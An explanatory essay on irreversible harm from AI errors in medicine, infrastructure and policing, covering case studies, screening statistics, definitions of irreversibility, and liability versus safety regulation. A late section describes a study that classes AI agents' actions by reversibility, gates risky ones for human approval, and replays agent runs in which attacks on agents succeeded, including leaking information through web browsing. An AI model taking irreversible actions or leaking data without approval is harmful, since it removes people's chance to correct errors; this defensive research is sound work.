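# Irreversible Harm from AI Errors in Medicine, Infrastructure and Justice, and the Regulatory Standards It Calls For

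## How AI errors cause harm in medicine, infrastructure and justice

Businesses, hospitals, power companies and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work in which some mistakes lose people a little money and others leave a patient blind or an innocent person in jail. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that bereaved travellers could claim a discount after the flight, which the airline's rules did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, made the airline pay back the difference in fare.

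In 2023 the American company Acclarent warned hospitals that its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, could display the tip of one instrument in the wrong place. New software could correct the display. It could do nothing for a patient whom the fault had already injured, and the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists visual impairment and damage to the base of the skull among the possible injuries. (The FDA put the fault down to a software design change and did not mention AI, though the product had contained machine learning since 2021.)

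In a Florida car-theft case, face recognition software matched surveillance footage to a man who lived 400 miles away in North Carolina. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but he had already spent nearly three months in jail, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). A court could award him lost wages, but that would not undo his time in jail.

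The passenger suffered a compensable harm, meaning that money or a substitute can make the victim about as well off as before. Lost sight and lost months are irreversible harms, because nobody can restore the person to the earlier state at any cost or within a time that matters. Many people who write about AI regulation therefore argue that systems whose errors can do irreversible harm need stricter testing and oversight before anyone relies on them, and that the strictness should depend on severity, meaning how bad the harm is if it happens.

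### From a wrong output to a harm

An AI error causes harm only if a person or machine acts on it, the check that should have caught it fails, and the effect occurs before anyone notices. The passenger who bought tickets based on the chatbot's answer discovered the error within weeks, when only money had changed hands. A surgeon guided by a false display may have only seconds to notice the error.

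Most errors stop before they cause harm. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 460,000 women in the German breast screening programme, where radiologists could choose to use software that tags some scans as normal. In the group read with AI support, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them and found 20 cancers. Because of that check, the software's 20 errors led to nothing worse than an extra reading.

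The probability of harm is the product of the links:

P(harm) = P(wrong output) × P(someone acts on it) × P(the check fails) × P(the effect lands before anyone notices)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it, and this matters most for the check. In an invented example, a system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and staff would act on all 100 if nobody stopped them. A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes lets 10 through. But if the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes people usually make and only 40% of this system's mistakes, because they look convincing, then 60 get through, which the reviewer's general record would not have predicted.

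A witness's choice from a photo line-up is a poor check on face recognition software. The software picks a man because he looks like the culprit, so the witness is likely to pick him too. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes this argument in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), a statement about a client whom police arrested after a false match. The ACLU is a party to that lawsuit, but the reasoning does not depend on the facts of the case. In medicine, Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how doctors perform with AI support, found reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI suggestion was wrong. Sánchez rates this evidence as weak because it comes from single studies or studies with design limits.

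### False positives and false negatives

A false positive flags something that is not there, such as cancer in a healthy breast or a suspect's face in an innocent man's photograph, and a false negative misses something that is there. Which does more harm depends on the setting. On a medical scan, a false negative can leave a tumour to grow, while a false positive usually means more tests and some weeks of worry. In a police search for a suspect, a false positive can put an innocent person in jail.

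The number of false positives a system produces depends on both how rare the condition is and how accurate the system is. The table below uses results that Sánchez reports from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Another 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screening rounds. The table's figures are rounded to whole women.

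| Per 1,000 women screened | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 6 | 15 (false positives) | 21 |
| Not recalled | 2 (false negatives) | 977 | 979 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

So 15 of the 21 recalls, about 70%, are false alarms, even though the process is right about 98.5% of healthy women. This is because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 124 to 1, so the 1.5% of them who are wrongly recalled outnumber the women with cancer who are correctly recalled. If 80 of the 1,000 women had cancer and the error rates stayed the same, about 64 recalls would be right and 14 wrong. (The table may slightly overcount misses, because it includes every cancer that appeared between rounds, and some of these may have been invisible at the time of the scan.) In the German programme, the proportion of false alarms was higher. Eisemann and colleagues estimate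 that 17.9% of recalls with AI support led to a cancer diagnosis, against 14.9% without it.

Most alarms are false when the condition being sought is rare compared with the false-positive rate, not simply when it is rare. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial of live face recognition and got 209 alerts, of which they counted eight as incorrect, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. About 96% of the alerts were right, even though the people sought were far rarer in the crowd than cancer is among screened women, because false alerts, at roughly one in 113,000 scans, were much rarer than true matches. These are the police's own numbers, and they don't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

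A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The readings in the table are right for 983 women in 1,000. A rule that recalled nobody would be right for 992 but would miss every cancer.

Developers can usually trade missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which a system raises an alarm, but a poor system can have many of both. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation of a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

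### What AI does in the three settings

Abulibdeh and colleagues count 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, 78% of them for radiology. Many sort or mark scans. The German software tags the least suspicious mammograms and, when a radiologist has cleared a scan that it rates as highly suspicious, shows an alert prompting a second look. Other devices work during a procedure. Sánchez describes a trial in which software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous polyp from 40.4% to 54.8%. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes the TruDi software, which identifies parts of a patient's anatomy during surgery and calculates a route between two points that the surgeon picks.

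In nearly all of these uses, a clinician reviews the output before it affects the patient. One exception is an autonomous system that screened 900 diabetic patients for eye disease in a trial, without a specialist reading the images. It detected 87.2% of cases.

Power grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so they forecast demand and schedule power stations accordingly. Machine-learning models can make these forecasts from past demand, weather and the calendar. A forecast that is too high wastes fuel, and one that is too low can leave the grid short of power on the coldest evening of the year. Software can also control equipment directly, such as the pumps in a water network or the cooling in a large building. In infrastructure, machines often act on a system's output without human review, and the safeguard is another machine, such as a relay that disconnects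 a power line when the current exceeds a limit. Because one forecast or controller serves many people, a single error can affect all of them at once, whereas a misread scan affects one patient.

Police use face recognition in two ways. Live systems compare passers-by with a list of people officers want to find. Eurasia Review reports that the British Home Office linked these systems to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. Retrospective searches start from a picture of an unknown person and return possible names. British police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on their national database. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, every name the search returns is a false positive.

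Some American courts also use risk scores, which draw on facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Judges may consult these scores when deciding on bail. Errors in the scores are unusually hard to detect. A court finds out when a released defendant absconds, but a defendant kept in jail because of a mistaken score cannot show that he would have come back, so the error may never be noticed.

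### Rules before release and liability afterwards

The law can require a developer to produce evidence of an AI system's safety before anyone uses it on real people. It can also impose liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened.

Pre-release requirements vary widely. The FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs, but most AI devices have reached the American market through a route called 510(k), under which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Reuters notes that the older product may have had no AI in it. Applying the rules well also depends on skilled staff, and former and current FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in the agency's main assessment unit left in early 2025, through layoffs or by choice. The FDA is still deciding how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, the kind behind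 chatbots, before sale and how to monitor them afterwards, and has invited comments on both.

Liability has advantages over this: nobody has to predict which products will fail, useful products are not held up, and a court judges what happened in an actual case. But it depends on proof. The Air Canada passenger had to show that the airline's statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it cost money. A screenshot of the chat helped a great deal. Two patients who suffered strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 allege in lawsuits that TruDi's AI contributed. The product's current owner told Reuters that no credible evidence supports a link. The injury reports that the FDA collects are not designed to establish causes. Both suits were still open when Reuters published its report.

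Recalling a faulty AI medical device can protect later patients, but it comes too late for the first one harmed. Reuters cites a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. That is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. It suggests that a fair number of faults are found only once devices are in use, though the figure does not show how many of them a stricter test would have found.

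### The argument in five premises

The case for stricter rules can be written out as follows.

1. Some AI errors cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. Payment and later correction do not make such harm good.
3. Safeguards against it must therefore act before the error takes effect.
4. The strictness of those safeguards should rise with the severity of the harm.
5. Testing before release and human oversight can supply that strictness.

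Therefore, AI systems whose errors can do severe and irreversible harm should face stricter testing and oversight before use than other AI systems do.

Premise 3 contains an inference that is less secure than it looks. Damages are paid after the harm, but a company that expects to lose a lawsuit has a reason to take care before it sells anything. A defender of liability can therefore accept premises 1 and 2 and still say that the threat of damages is a sufficient safeguard. Answering this requires evidence that the threat is too weak, perhaps because victims cannot prove the cause or because the company could not pay.

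Premise 4 has wide appeal, but applying it raises the question of who does the grading. In *HALF*, a method for testing language models for bias, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) give medical, legal, mental health and recruitment uses three times the weight of chatbots and news summaries, reasoning that errors there can do irreversible harm. They acknowledge that the grouping is subjective and that a tool's category can change with its use. Translation counts as moderate, for example, but medical translation would be severe. A lost job opportunity may not belong in the same group as a missed diagnosis. The method also averages the weighted scores, so good results elsewhere can offset a poor medical result. A safety rule built on premise 4 would presumably set a minimum for each use, regardless of results elsewhere.

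Premise 5 is an empirical claim, and it could be false even if the other four are true. If tests on stored data are a poor guide to performance in a hospital, or if reviewers tend to accept the AI's output, then stricter requirements would add paperwork and delay without improving safety much. In that case, the first four premises might support keeping AI out of some uses entirely.

None of the five includes the harm caused by delaying useful AI out of caution, either. In the MASAI trial, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In a programme that screens a million women a year, adopting such a system a year late would delay the detection of about 1,400 cancers, although the trial did not measure how many deaths earlier detection prevents.

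## What makes a harm irreversible

Premise 1, that some AI errors cause harm nobody can undo, depends on what counts as undoing a harm. As defined earlier, a harm is irreversible if nobody can restore the person or system to the earlier state at any cost, or if nobody can do so within a time that matters. People use "irreversible" for three different situations, not all of which fit this definition.

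### Impossible, impractical and replaceable

Sometimes restoration is physically impossible, as when a patient has died. Sometimes it is possible but costs too much or takes too long, as when a town goes without reliable power while its utility waits many months for a new high-voltage transformer. And sometimes the thing itself cannot be recovered but a substitute does the same job, as when a courier loses a kettle and replaces it with another of the same model.

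A harm is clearly irreversible when repair is physically impossible. It is also irreversible when repair comes too late to help, but not merely because repair is expensive. Suppose a surgeon relies on a wrong AI reading and damages a patient's knee, and a second operation costing $200,000 would fully repair it. The harm is reversible even if the patient cannot pay, and the remedy is to make someone else pay through liability. But if the lawsuit takes six years and the knee can no longer be repaired by then, the harm has become irreversible.

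The lost kettle is a compensable harm, because the substitute leaves its owner about as well off. Substitutes often do less, as when an artificial leg restores only some of what the patient lost. In *Replacement and irreversibility*, Katz objects to a philosopher's view that restoring damaged ecosystems is a kind of moral repair, because restoration only replaces the old things with new ones. Few people would object to a new kettle on those grounds, because they wanted something to boil water and did not care which one. So whether a substitute is good enough depends on whether the owner valued the thing itself or the job it did.

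The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, doubts that a clear line separates reversible from irreversible harm. People can restore even a lost forest at some price, so he suggests asking what reversal would cost. That question suits forests, but regulators still have to decide which harms get stricter rules, and for injured people the obstacle to reversal is more often time than money.

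Whether a harm is irreversible depends partly on how long recovery takes. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out two definitions that the United Nations' climate panel has used. Under the older one, a change is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes much longer than the damage did. The newer one compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest". In medicine, the older definition would make a broken wrist irreversible, since a bone breaks in an instant and takes weeks to heal. The newer one avoids this but requires someone to choose the timescale. For a patient, that is presumably the part of life in which the loss matters. A child who regains hearing after five years may still have missed the years when speech is easiest to learn.

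Buhr and colleagues found 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of the concept of irreversibility or reversibility, and about three-quarters of them gave no definition.

### Is everything irreversible?

An obvious objection is that time does not run backwards, so every event is irreversible and the word distinguishes nothing. Sunstein (2010) grants in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in this sense. His 2008 essay gives the examples of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back, and a couple who spend July in Greece and cannot spend the same July elsewhere. Similarly, the Air Canada passenger who got his refund did not get back the hours he spent arguing for it. If those hours count, the chatbot's mistake and a blinding injury are both irreversible, and premise 1 is true but useless.

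Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. If the description is narrow enough, any act is irreversible. People who worry about irreversible damage to the environment use a broader description, a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. Sunstein also draws on environmental ethics to argue that some losses are of things people do not value on the same scale as money. A parent who loses a child, for example, has not lost something equal to any sum of money. This does not make such things infinitely valuable, since people accept small risks to their lives every day for pay or convenience.

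So a loss counts as irreversible if the thing lost matters to the person and nothing available can restore or replace it. A patient's sight meets both conditions, but the passenger's lost hours matter little, if at all, and the kettle can be replaced.

Calling a harm "irreversible" can involve a value judgment as well as a factual one. Two people could agree on every medical fact about a stiff finger and still disagree about whether the harm is irreversible, because one of them is considering what it means for a pianist. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses and examines whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative. Buhr and colleagues conclude that the word both describes and evaluates in environmental research but is neutral in thermodynamics, where nearly every real process is irreversible.

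"Irreversible" is probably not too subjective a word for a regulation, as long as the regulator says in advance which losses count. Nearly everyone treats life, sight, the use of one's limbs and long stretches of freedom as things money does not replace. People disagree more about privacy, reputation and livelihood. Outsiders may also never know whether what they did to repair a loss was enough, a practical difficulty that Sunstein (2018) mentions in passing in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*.

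### Irreversible is not the same as severe

Irreversibility and severity are separate measures, and either can be high while the other is low.

| | Reversible or replaceable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | A lost parcel | A small scar |
| **Severe** | A week in hospital with full recovery | A death |

The two are related, because a harm that never ends has longer to do damage. As a rough formula:

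severity ≈ loss per day × number of days the loss lasts

Blindness that lasts 40 years involves the same loss per day as blindness that lasts a week, but it goes on for about 2,000 times as long. A small scar that lasts 40 years involves a daily loss close to nothing, so the total stays small. (Multiplying daily loss by duration doesn't work for death, which leaves nobody to bear a daily loss.) Sunstein similarly describes irreversibility as an amplifier of how serious a harm is, and gives the loss of a wisdom tooth as an example of a permanent loss that calls for no special precautions. He also points to American courts, which can order someone to stop an activity while a lawsuit is running. The person who asks for the order must show that the harm is both irreparable and serious.

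Irreversibility may not need its own rule if it only makes harm more severe. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed two principles. Under the first, regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later, an idea related to the value of waiting. Under the second, they should take special precautions against catastrophes. Two years later he accepted that, if irreversibility matters only because it makes harm more severe, the first principle is part of the second or of a similar rule for significant harms.

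Whether an AI error is reversible affects when safeguards have to work. Hospital staff who notice a reversible error can correct it, so monitoring the system and repairing mistakes quickly gives patients some protection. If the error is irreversible, only safeguards that acted beforehand could have protected that patient. Severity still matters for deciding how much effort a safeguard deserves, since a rule based only on irreversibility would wrongly rank a minor permanent scar above a week in hospital.

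Researchers who test AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools, have begun to vary the severity and the reversibility of harm separately. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,249 test items built from 157 recorded agent runs, in part by changing one of six sources of risk at a time, including harm intensity and reversibility. A changed scenario was kept only if a panel of language models classified the intended property as changed and the others as unchanged. Changing reversibility alone is hard. *AURA-Eval* illustrates it by contrasting a deleted file that the user can still recover with confidential information exposed in public, but in most cases the exposure is also the more severe harm. Regulators sometimes combine severity and reversibility on purpose, as Canada does when it grades automated government decisions.

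### The detection window

Whether an error does permanent harm often depends on when somebody notices it. Suppose a system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse gives it, and an antidote works only within an hour. The hour is the detection window, the time during which the harm is still reversible. The error becomes permanent if

time to notice + time to act > length of the window

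Suppose also that staff need 15 minutes to fetch and give the antidote, so they must notice the error within 45 minutes. If nurses check the patient every hour, every check reveals the error, and the error is equally likely to happen at any moment between checks, they will be too late in 25% of cases. With checks every four hours, they will be too late in about 81%. With checks every 45 minutes, they would always be in time. The numbers are invented, but only the interval between checks changes, while the drug, the software and the mistake stay the same. So a developer cannot say whether its system's errors are reversible without knowing how the hospital will use it.

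The time available to correct an error before the harm becomes permanent varies widely. A surgeon may have only seconds to correct a misplaced instrument tip. A false negative on a scan may leave months, but a patient with a clear result goes home, and nothing prompts anyone to look again. A false positive leads to extra tests, which give staff a chance to discover the mistake. This is one reason missed cases are often the more dangerous error in medicine.

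The chance to undo a mistake can also pass because other people build on it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this with small text files in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint about the actions of AI agents. They applied an agent's edit to a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but erased the later edit in all eight trials. A method that merges changes kept the later edit in the four trials where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the four where they were on the same line, it stopped and left the conflict for a person to resolve. These tests were small and synthetic, so they do not show how often the problem arises, but the mechanism is general. For example, if three doctors have written prescriptions based on a wrong entry in a patient's record, correcting the entry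 means revisiting all three prescriptions too.

In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a database tool made its change permanent before it reported back to the agent, so the ordinary command for cancelling a change could no longer undo it. They could still restore the old value where they had saved it beforehand. Saving a copy is an easy way to extend the time in which a data error can be undone, but an injured body can't be restored this way.

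### Five hard cases

Finding a cancer six months late makes no difference to some patients, because the tumour grows slowly and the same treatment still works, but in others the cancer spreads beyond cure. Suppose 90 in 100 patients survive if doctors find the cancer now and 80 in 100 survive if they find it six months later. The delay then causes ten of the 20 deaths. The harm is irreversible and severe for those ten patients and may be slight for many of the rest. Because usually nobody can tell which ten would have lived, doctors can describe the harm confidently only for the group.

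A man wrongly jailed for eight days gets his freedom back on release, but not the eight days. A week in hospital is also lost for good, but the table lists it as reversible because most of the harm is the illness, which passes completely. In jail, most of the harm is the lost time, together with the fear and the fact that the state held an innocent man against his will. The harm of eight days in jail is therefore irreversible, though much less severe than that of the nearly three months the man in the Florida car-theft case spent there.

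The leak of a medical record is irreversible in the strictest sense once someone outside the clinic has read the record, because nobody can make that person forget what they read. The severity ranges from almost nothing, if the leak reveals only an old vaccination date, to the loss of a job or a marriage. If the clinic withdraws the file before anyone opens it, the patient may have lost nothing, although proving that nobody opened it can be difficult.

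If a bank's software wrongly freezes a shop's account for two days, money can usually compensate for the harm. But if the freeze lasts until the shop goes bankrupt, the owner may get every pound back two years later and still not have the shop, because its staff and customers have gone elsewhere. Poorer victims suffer irreversible harm sooner, since they have less to live on while they wait. A false debt notice, such as those that Australia's Robodebt scheme sent to welfare recipients, can do lasting harm to someone's health even if the government later cancels the debt.

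The harm a false accusation does to a person's reputation is partly reversible. Unlike a leaked record that is true, a false accusation can be corrected. A newspaper can retract a story, and prosecutors can drop charges. But corrections rarely reach everyone who heard the accusation, and an employer who quietly rejected an applicant because of it will not reopen the vacancy. How much of the harm can be reversed depends on how many people heard the accusation and how soon the correction follows.

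Financial and reputational harm differ from bodily harm and lost liberty in degree, because they are usually easier to reverse. There are exceptions, since a broken wrist usually heals and a bankruptcy can lead to the loss of a home or a marriage. A rule that treated every medical error as irreversible and every financial error as compensable would therefore get a fair number of cases wrong. It would be better to judge each use of AI by what its worst credible error would take away and how much time there would be to correct it.

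### Sorting an AI agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi try to define reversibility precisely enough for software to assess it. They sort the actions of AI agents into five reversibility classes and suggest a policy for each on when an agent may act alone.

| Class | Name | What it means | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The action changes nothing outside, such as reading a file | Act alone |
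| R1 | Restorable | The user can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access, passwords, availability and physical things | Ask every time |
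| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

R4 corresponds roughly to impossible restoration, R3 to impractical restoration and R2 to a loss with a substitute. R1 applies only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the user has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outside party has seen the change or acted on it. An audit log can meet only the first of these conditions.

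The classifier uses a registry of 536 tools, such as commands for editing files or querying databases. Each tool has a base class that reflects the broadest effect it can have. Rules can assign a lower class to a narrower use, so previewing an edit ranks below making it. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class, and any action the classifier does not recognise gets R4. This step uses no AI model, though Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft the registry.

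A gate then applies the policy. By default, it requires a person's approval for anything in R2, R3 or R4 and leaves the software's existing permissions in force for R0 and R1. An operator can lower an action to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but if the save fails, the original class applies. Operators cannot lower a disclosure this way, because restoring a backup does not erase what people have learned. Once an agent has read data during a session, the gate treats any action that could send information out as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination.

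The software assigned the expected class in all 738 checks, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected classes from the software's own rules, so the checks show only that it follows them. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings he gave, 75 matched the registry and 67 were higher. He agreed with one of the registry's 31 R1 labels. Neither set of labels is a proven standard, but the pattern suggests that people who consider what could go wrong find exact restoration rarer than it first appears.

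Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where the gate would have stepped in. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack on the agent to a particular action. The gate would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval for any action that changes something would have caught 18. The 11 extra cases all depend on treating web browsing as a way for information to leak out. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, or for about one action in five, compared with 1,895 times for the simpler rule. Nobody reran the agents with the gate switched on, so the results do not show that it would have prevented any harm.

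Waghmare and Sufi state that reversibility does not replace severity, authorisation or field-specific limits. In their classification, sending a customer a birthday greeting and publishing the customer's medical file are both R4, because neither the message nor the file can be taken back once someone has read it. A mistaken transfer of a pensioner's savings fits R2 if the bank can return the money for a fixed fee, but if the return takes three weeks in January, the pensioner may go without heating in the meantime. If the operator had given the agent a large enough budget for R2 actions, the agent would have made the transfer without asking for approval.

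## Why payment and later correction fall short

Under Premise 2, payment and later correction do not make up for irreversible harm. Payment could make up for the harm in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* because the passenger had lost only money. After wrong advice from the airline's chatbot, the passenger paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, to put the passenger where they would have been without the wrong advice.

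Correction worked too. An airline employee had admitted a year earlier that the chatbot's words were misleading, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The update could protect later passengers, and the refund repaired the harm to this one. If an error blinded someone, an update could still protect others, but a payment could not restore that person's sight.

### Same ends or other ends

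The political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the ends they already had, such as an assistant who reads aloud to a blinded scholar. Ends-displacing compensation offers different satisfactions in place of those ends, such as a paid cruise for a bereaved person.

Means-replacing compensation fully makes up for lost money, since one dollar buys what another does. It only partly makes up for a lost leg. An artificial leg and a ramp at the office may give an accountant back most of a working day, while a dancer may regain the ability to walk but lose the career. It makes up for very little of a lost year of freedom. The state can replace a year's wages, but a father who was in jail during his daughter's first year cannot have that year with her later, so any further payment buys him something else.

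Goodin argues that this matters even if the payment is large enough to leave the father as satisfied as before, because people have chosen their ends, and someone who forces new ones on them overrides that choice. He compares it to selling a man's house without asking him, for an excellent price he might have accepted. Goodin sees nothing wrong with a painter selling a unique canvas, because the painter chose to part with it.

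Goodin argues that victims should get ends-displacing compensation when nothing better is available, but that it cannot by itself justify inflicting the loss. A hospital that expects its new software to blind two patients a year could defend the software by showing that it saves the sight of many more, but not by pointing to a fund for damages.

People's spending suggests that they see the difference between preventing a harm and being compensated for it. Goodin takes an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a woman would pay $5,000 to cut her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. That puts the value of avoiding the disease at $100,000. Yet it would be rational for her to insure only her medical bills, because an insurance payment could not restore the breast that prevention might save.

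*The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article about islanders who lose their homeland, argues that neither of Goodin's kinds of compensation works for such a loss and that offering people other ends can sometimes add to the harm. According to Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, the dominant view is that compensation does not fully repair a moral wrong unless an apology or punishment accompanies it, so an apology might help to repair the wrong done to a man in jail.

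### When courts act before the harm

Courts can order an activity stopped during a lawsuit because damages are sometimes the wrong remedy. *The Interlocutory Injunction and Irreparable Harm* (Perell, 1989) describes an old principle that limits such orders to cases of irreparable harm, an injury that damages cannot adequately compensate.

The Supreme Court of Canada gave a widely used definition of irreparable harm in *RJR -- MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1994), a case involving tobacco companies. Whether harm is irreparable depends on its nature, not its size. The harm either cannot be measured in money or cannot be cured, usually because the victim could never collect the damages.

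Irreparable harm, in the legal sense, is a wider category than irreversible harm. Mondaq's *Did the Québec court apply a lower standard for interlocutory injunctions* describes a patent dispute in which the judge counted a company's lost goodwill and the risk of losing its distributors as irreparable harm. A company can recover from both, but a court would struggle to put a figure on them.

Judges can act on incomplete evidence when waiting would do one side much more damage than acting would do the other. *Memorandum Decision and Order*, a ruling by a federal court in Idaho, sets out the version of the rule that applies in the western United States. A party that cannot yet show it will probably win may still get a temporary order if, among other things, the case raises serious questions, irreparable injury is likely and the balance of hardship tips sharply in its favor.

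The same reasoning supports safeguards before release, but court orders alone cannot provide them, because someone has to foresee the harm and ask for the order. A patient who will be injured next month by an undiscovered fault has no reason to go to court today.

### Shavell's four conditions

None of this refutes the reply to premise 3, that a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand. But whether that reason is strong enough depends on the circumstances. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four circumstances that determine whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better.

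The case for liability is stronger when companies understand a risk and the ways to reduce it better than officials do, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the companies. The case for regulation is stronger when companies could not pay for all the harm they might do, or would often escape a lawsuit. Liability is usually cheaper to administer, since a lawsuit costs money only after someone is hurt, while officials have to check safe products as well as dangerous ones.

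The table applies the four conditions to the airline's chatbot and to AI that guides a surgeon.

| Condition | Airline chatbot | AI that guides surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The airline knew its own fare rules | The maker knows the software best, though a regulator can compare reports from many hospitals |
| Ability to pay | The airline could easily pay $812 | A large maker probably could, but a small one might not survive a few claims for lifelong disability |
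| Chance of a lawsuit | The passenger had a screenshot | The patient was asleep and has to separate the software's fault from the surgeon's |
| Administrative cost | A small-claims tribunal and $125 in fees | Expert witnesses and years of litigation, compared with the cost of testing every product |

All four conditions favour liability for the chatbot. They are mixed for the surgical AI, though the maker's better knowledge does favour liability. Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while the law should directly constrain activities that carry significant hazards to health or the environment. He wrote long before hospitals used this kind of software, but his conditions are general.

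Irreversibility is not among the four. In theory, a company would take proper care even with lives at stake if it could always pay, victims always sued successfully, and courts set damages high enough. So the case against relying on liability depends on evidence that the threat of liability is weak in practice. Irreversibility makes a weak threat worse, because the harm it fails to prevent cannot be repaired.

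### A precaution that the company skips

Suppose a company with $5 million in assets sells software that could cause an accident doing $100 million of harm. For $300,000, the company could cut the probability of the accident from 1% to 0.1%.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to victims | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Expected payment by the company | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |

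The precaution is worthwhile for society because it costs $300,000 and reduces expected harm by $900,000. But the company can lose at most $5 million, so the precaution would cost it more than it saves, and a company that looks only at its own costs will skip it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls people and companies "judgment proof" when they cannot fully pay what they owe for a harm.

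A company that victims always sue takes a precaution if

reduction in probability × the smaller of its assets and the harm > cost of the precaution

With these numbers, the company needs about $33 million in assets before the precaution pays for itself. But even a company that could pay the whole $100 million may skip the precaution if the cause of harm is hard to prove. If victims would win only one time in four, its expected saving is $225,000, which is less than the precaution costs.

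The example leaves out other reasons for a company to avoid harm. Managers may care about patients, and a bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its cash. A start-up with $5 million in the bank that investors value at $200 million has far more to lose than the table shows. Thin assets are therefore mainly a problem for small firms with poor prospects and for harms that exceed even a big firm's value. The difficulty of proof, however, affects firms of every size.

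### Rare errors and release-then-patch

Customers can punish a careless company without a lawsuit. Shavell (2008) argues in *Liability for Accidents* that customers who know exactly how risky a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the maker a reason to improve it even without liability. This depends on what customers know. A chatbot that invents discounts will annoy people every week, and other customers will learn of the problem from their public complaints.

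When errors are rare, customers may learn almost nothing about a product's safety from their own experience. Suppose one surgical tool injures a patient in every 100,000 operations and a rival injures five times as many. A hospital that performs 1,000 of these operations a year for five years has a 95% chance of seeing no injuries with the safer tool and a 78% chance with the more dangerous one.

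Errors can also stay hidden. For example, a cancer that software missed looks much like one that grew quickly between scans. The person harmed is often not the buyer, since patients rarely choose a hospital's software and suspects never choose a police force's. A bad reputation therefore hurts the maker only if the buyer learns of the harm and cares enough to switch.

Software companies often release a product, watch for problems and patch them. This is sensible when mistakes are easy to reverse, because users find faults that tests miss. In a hypothetical case, billing software handles 2,000 patients a week and overcharges one in 1,000 of them by $50. Patients report one error in five, and the company investigates after three reports. By then about 15 patients have paid too much, and eight more will if the fix takes another four weeks. The company can reverse the harm by refunding the 23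 patients a total of $1,150.

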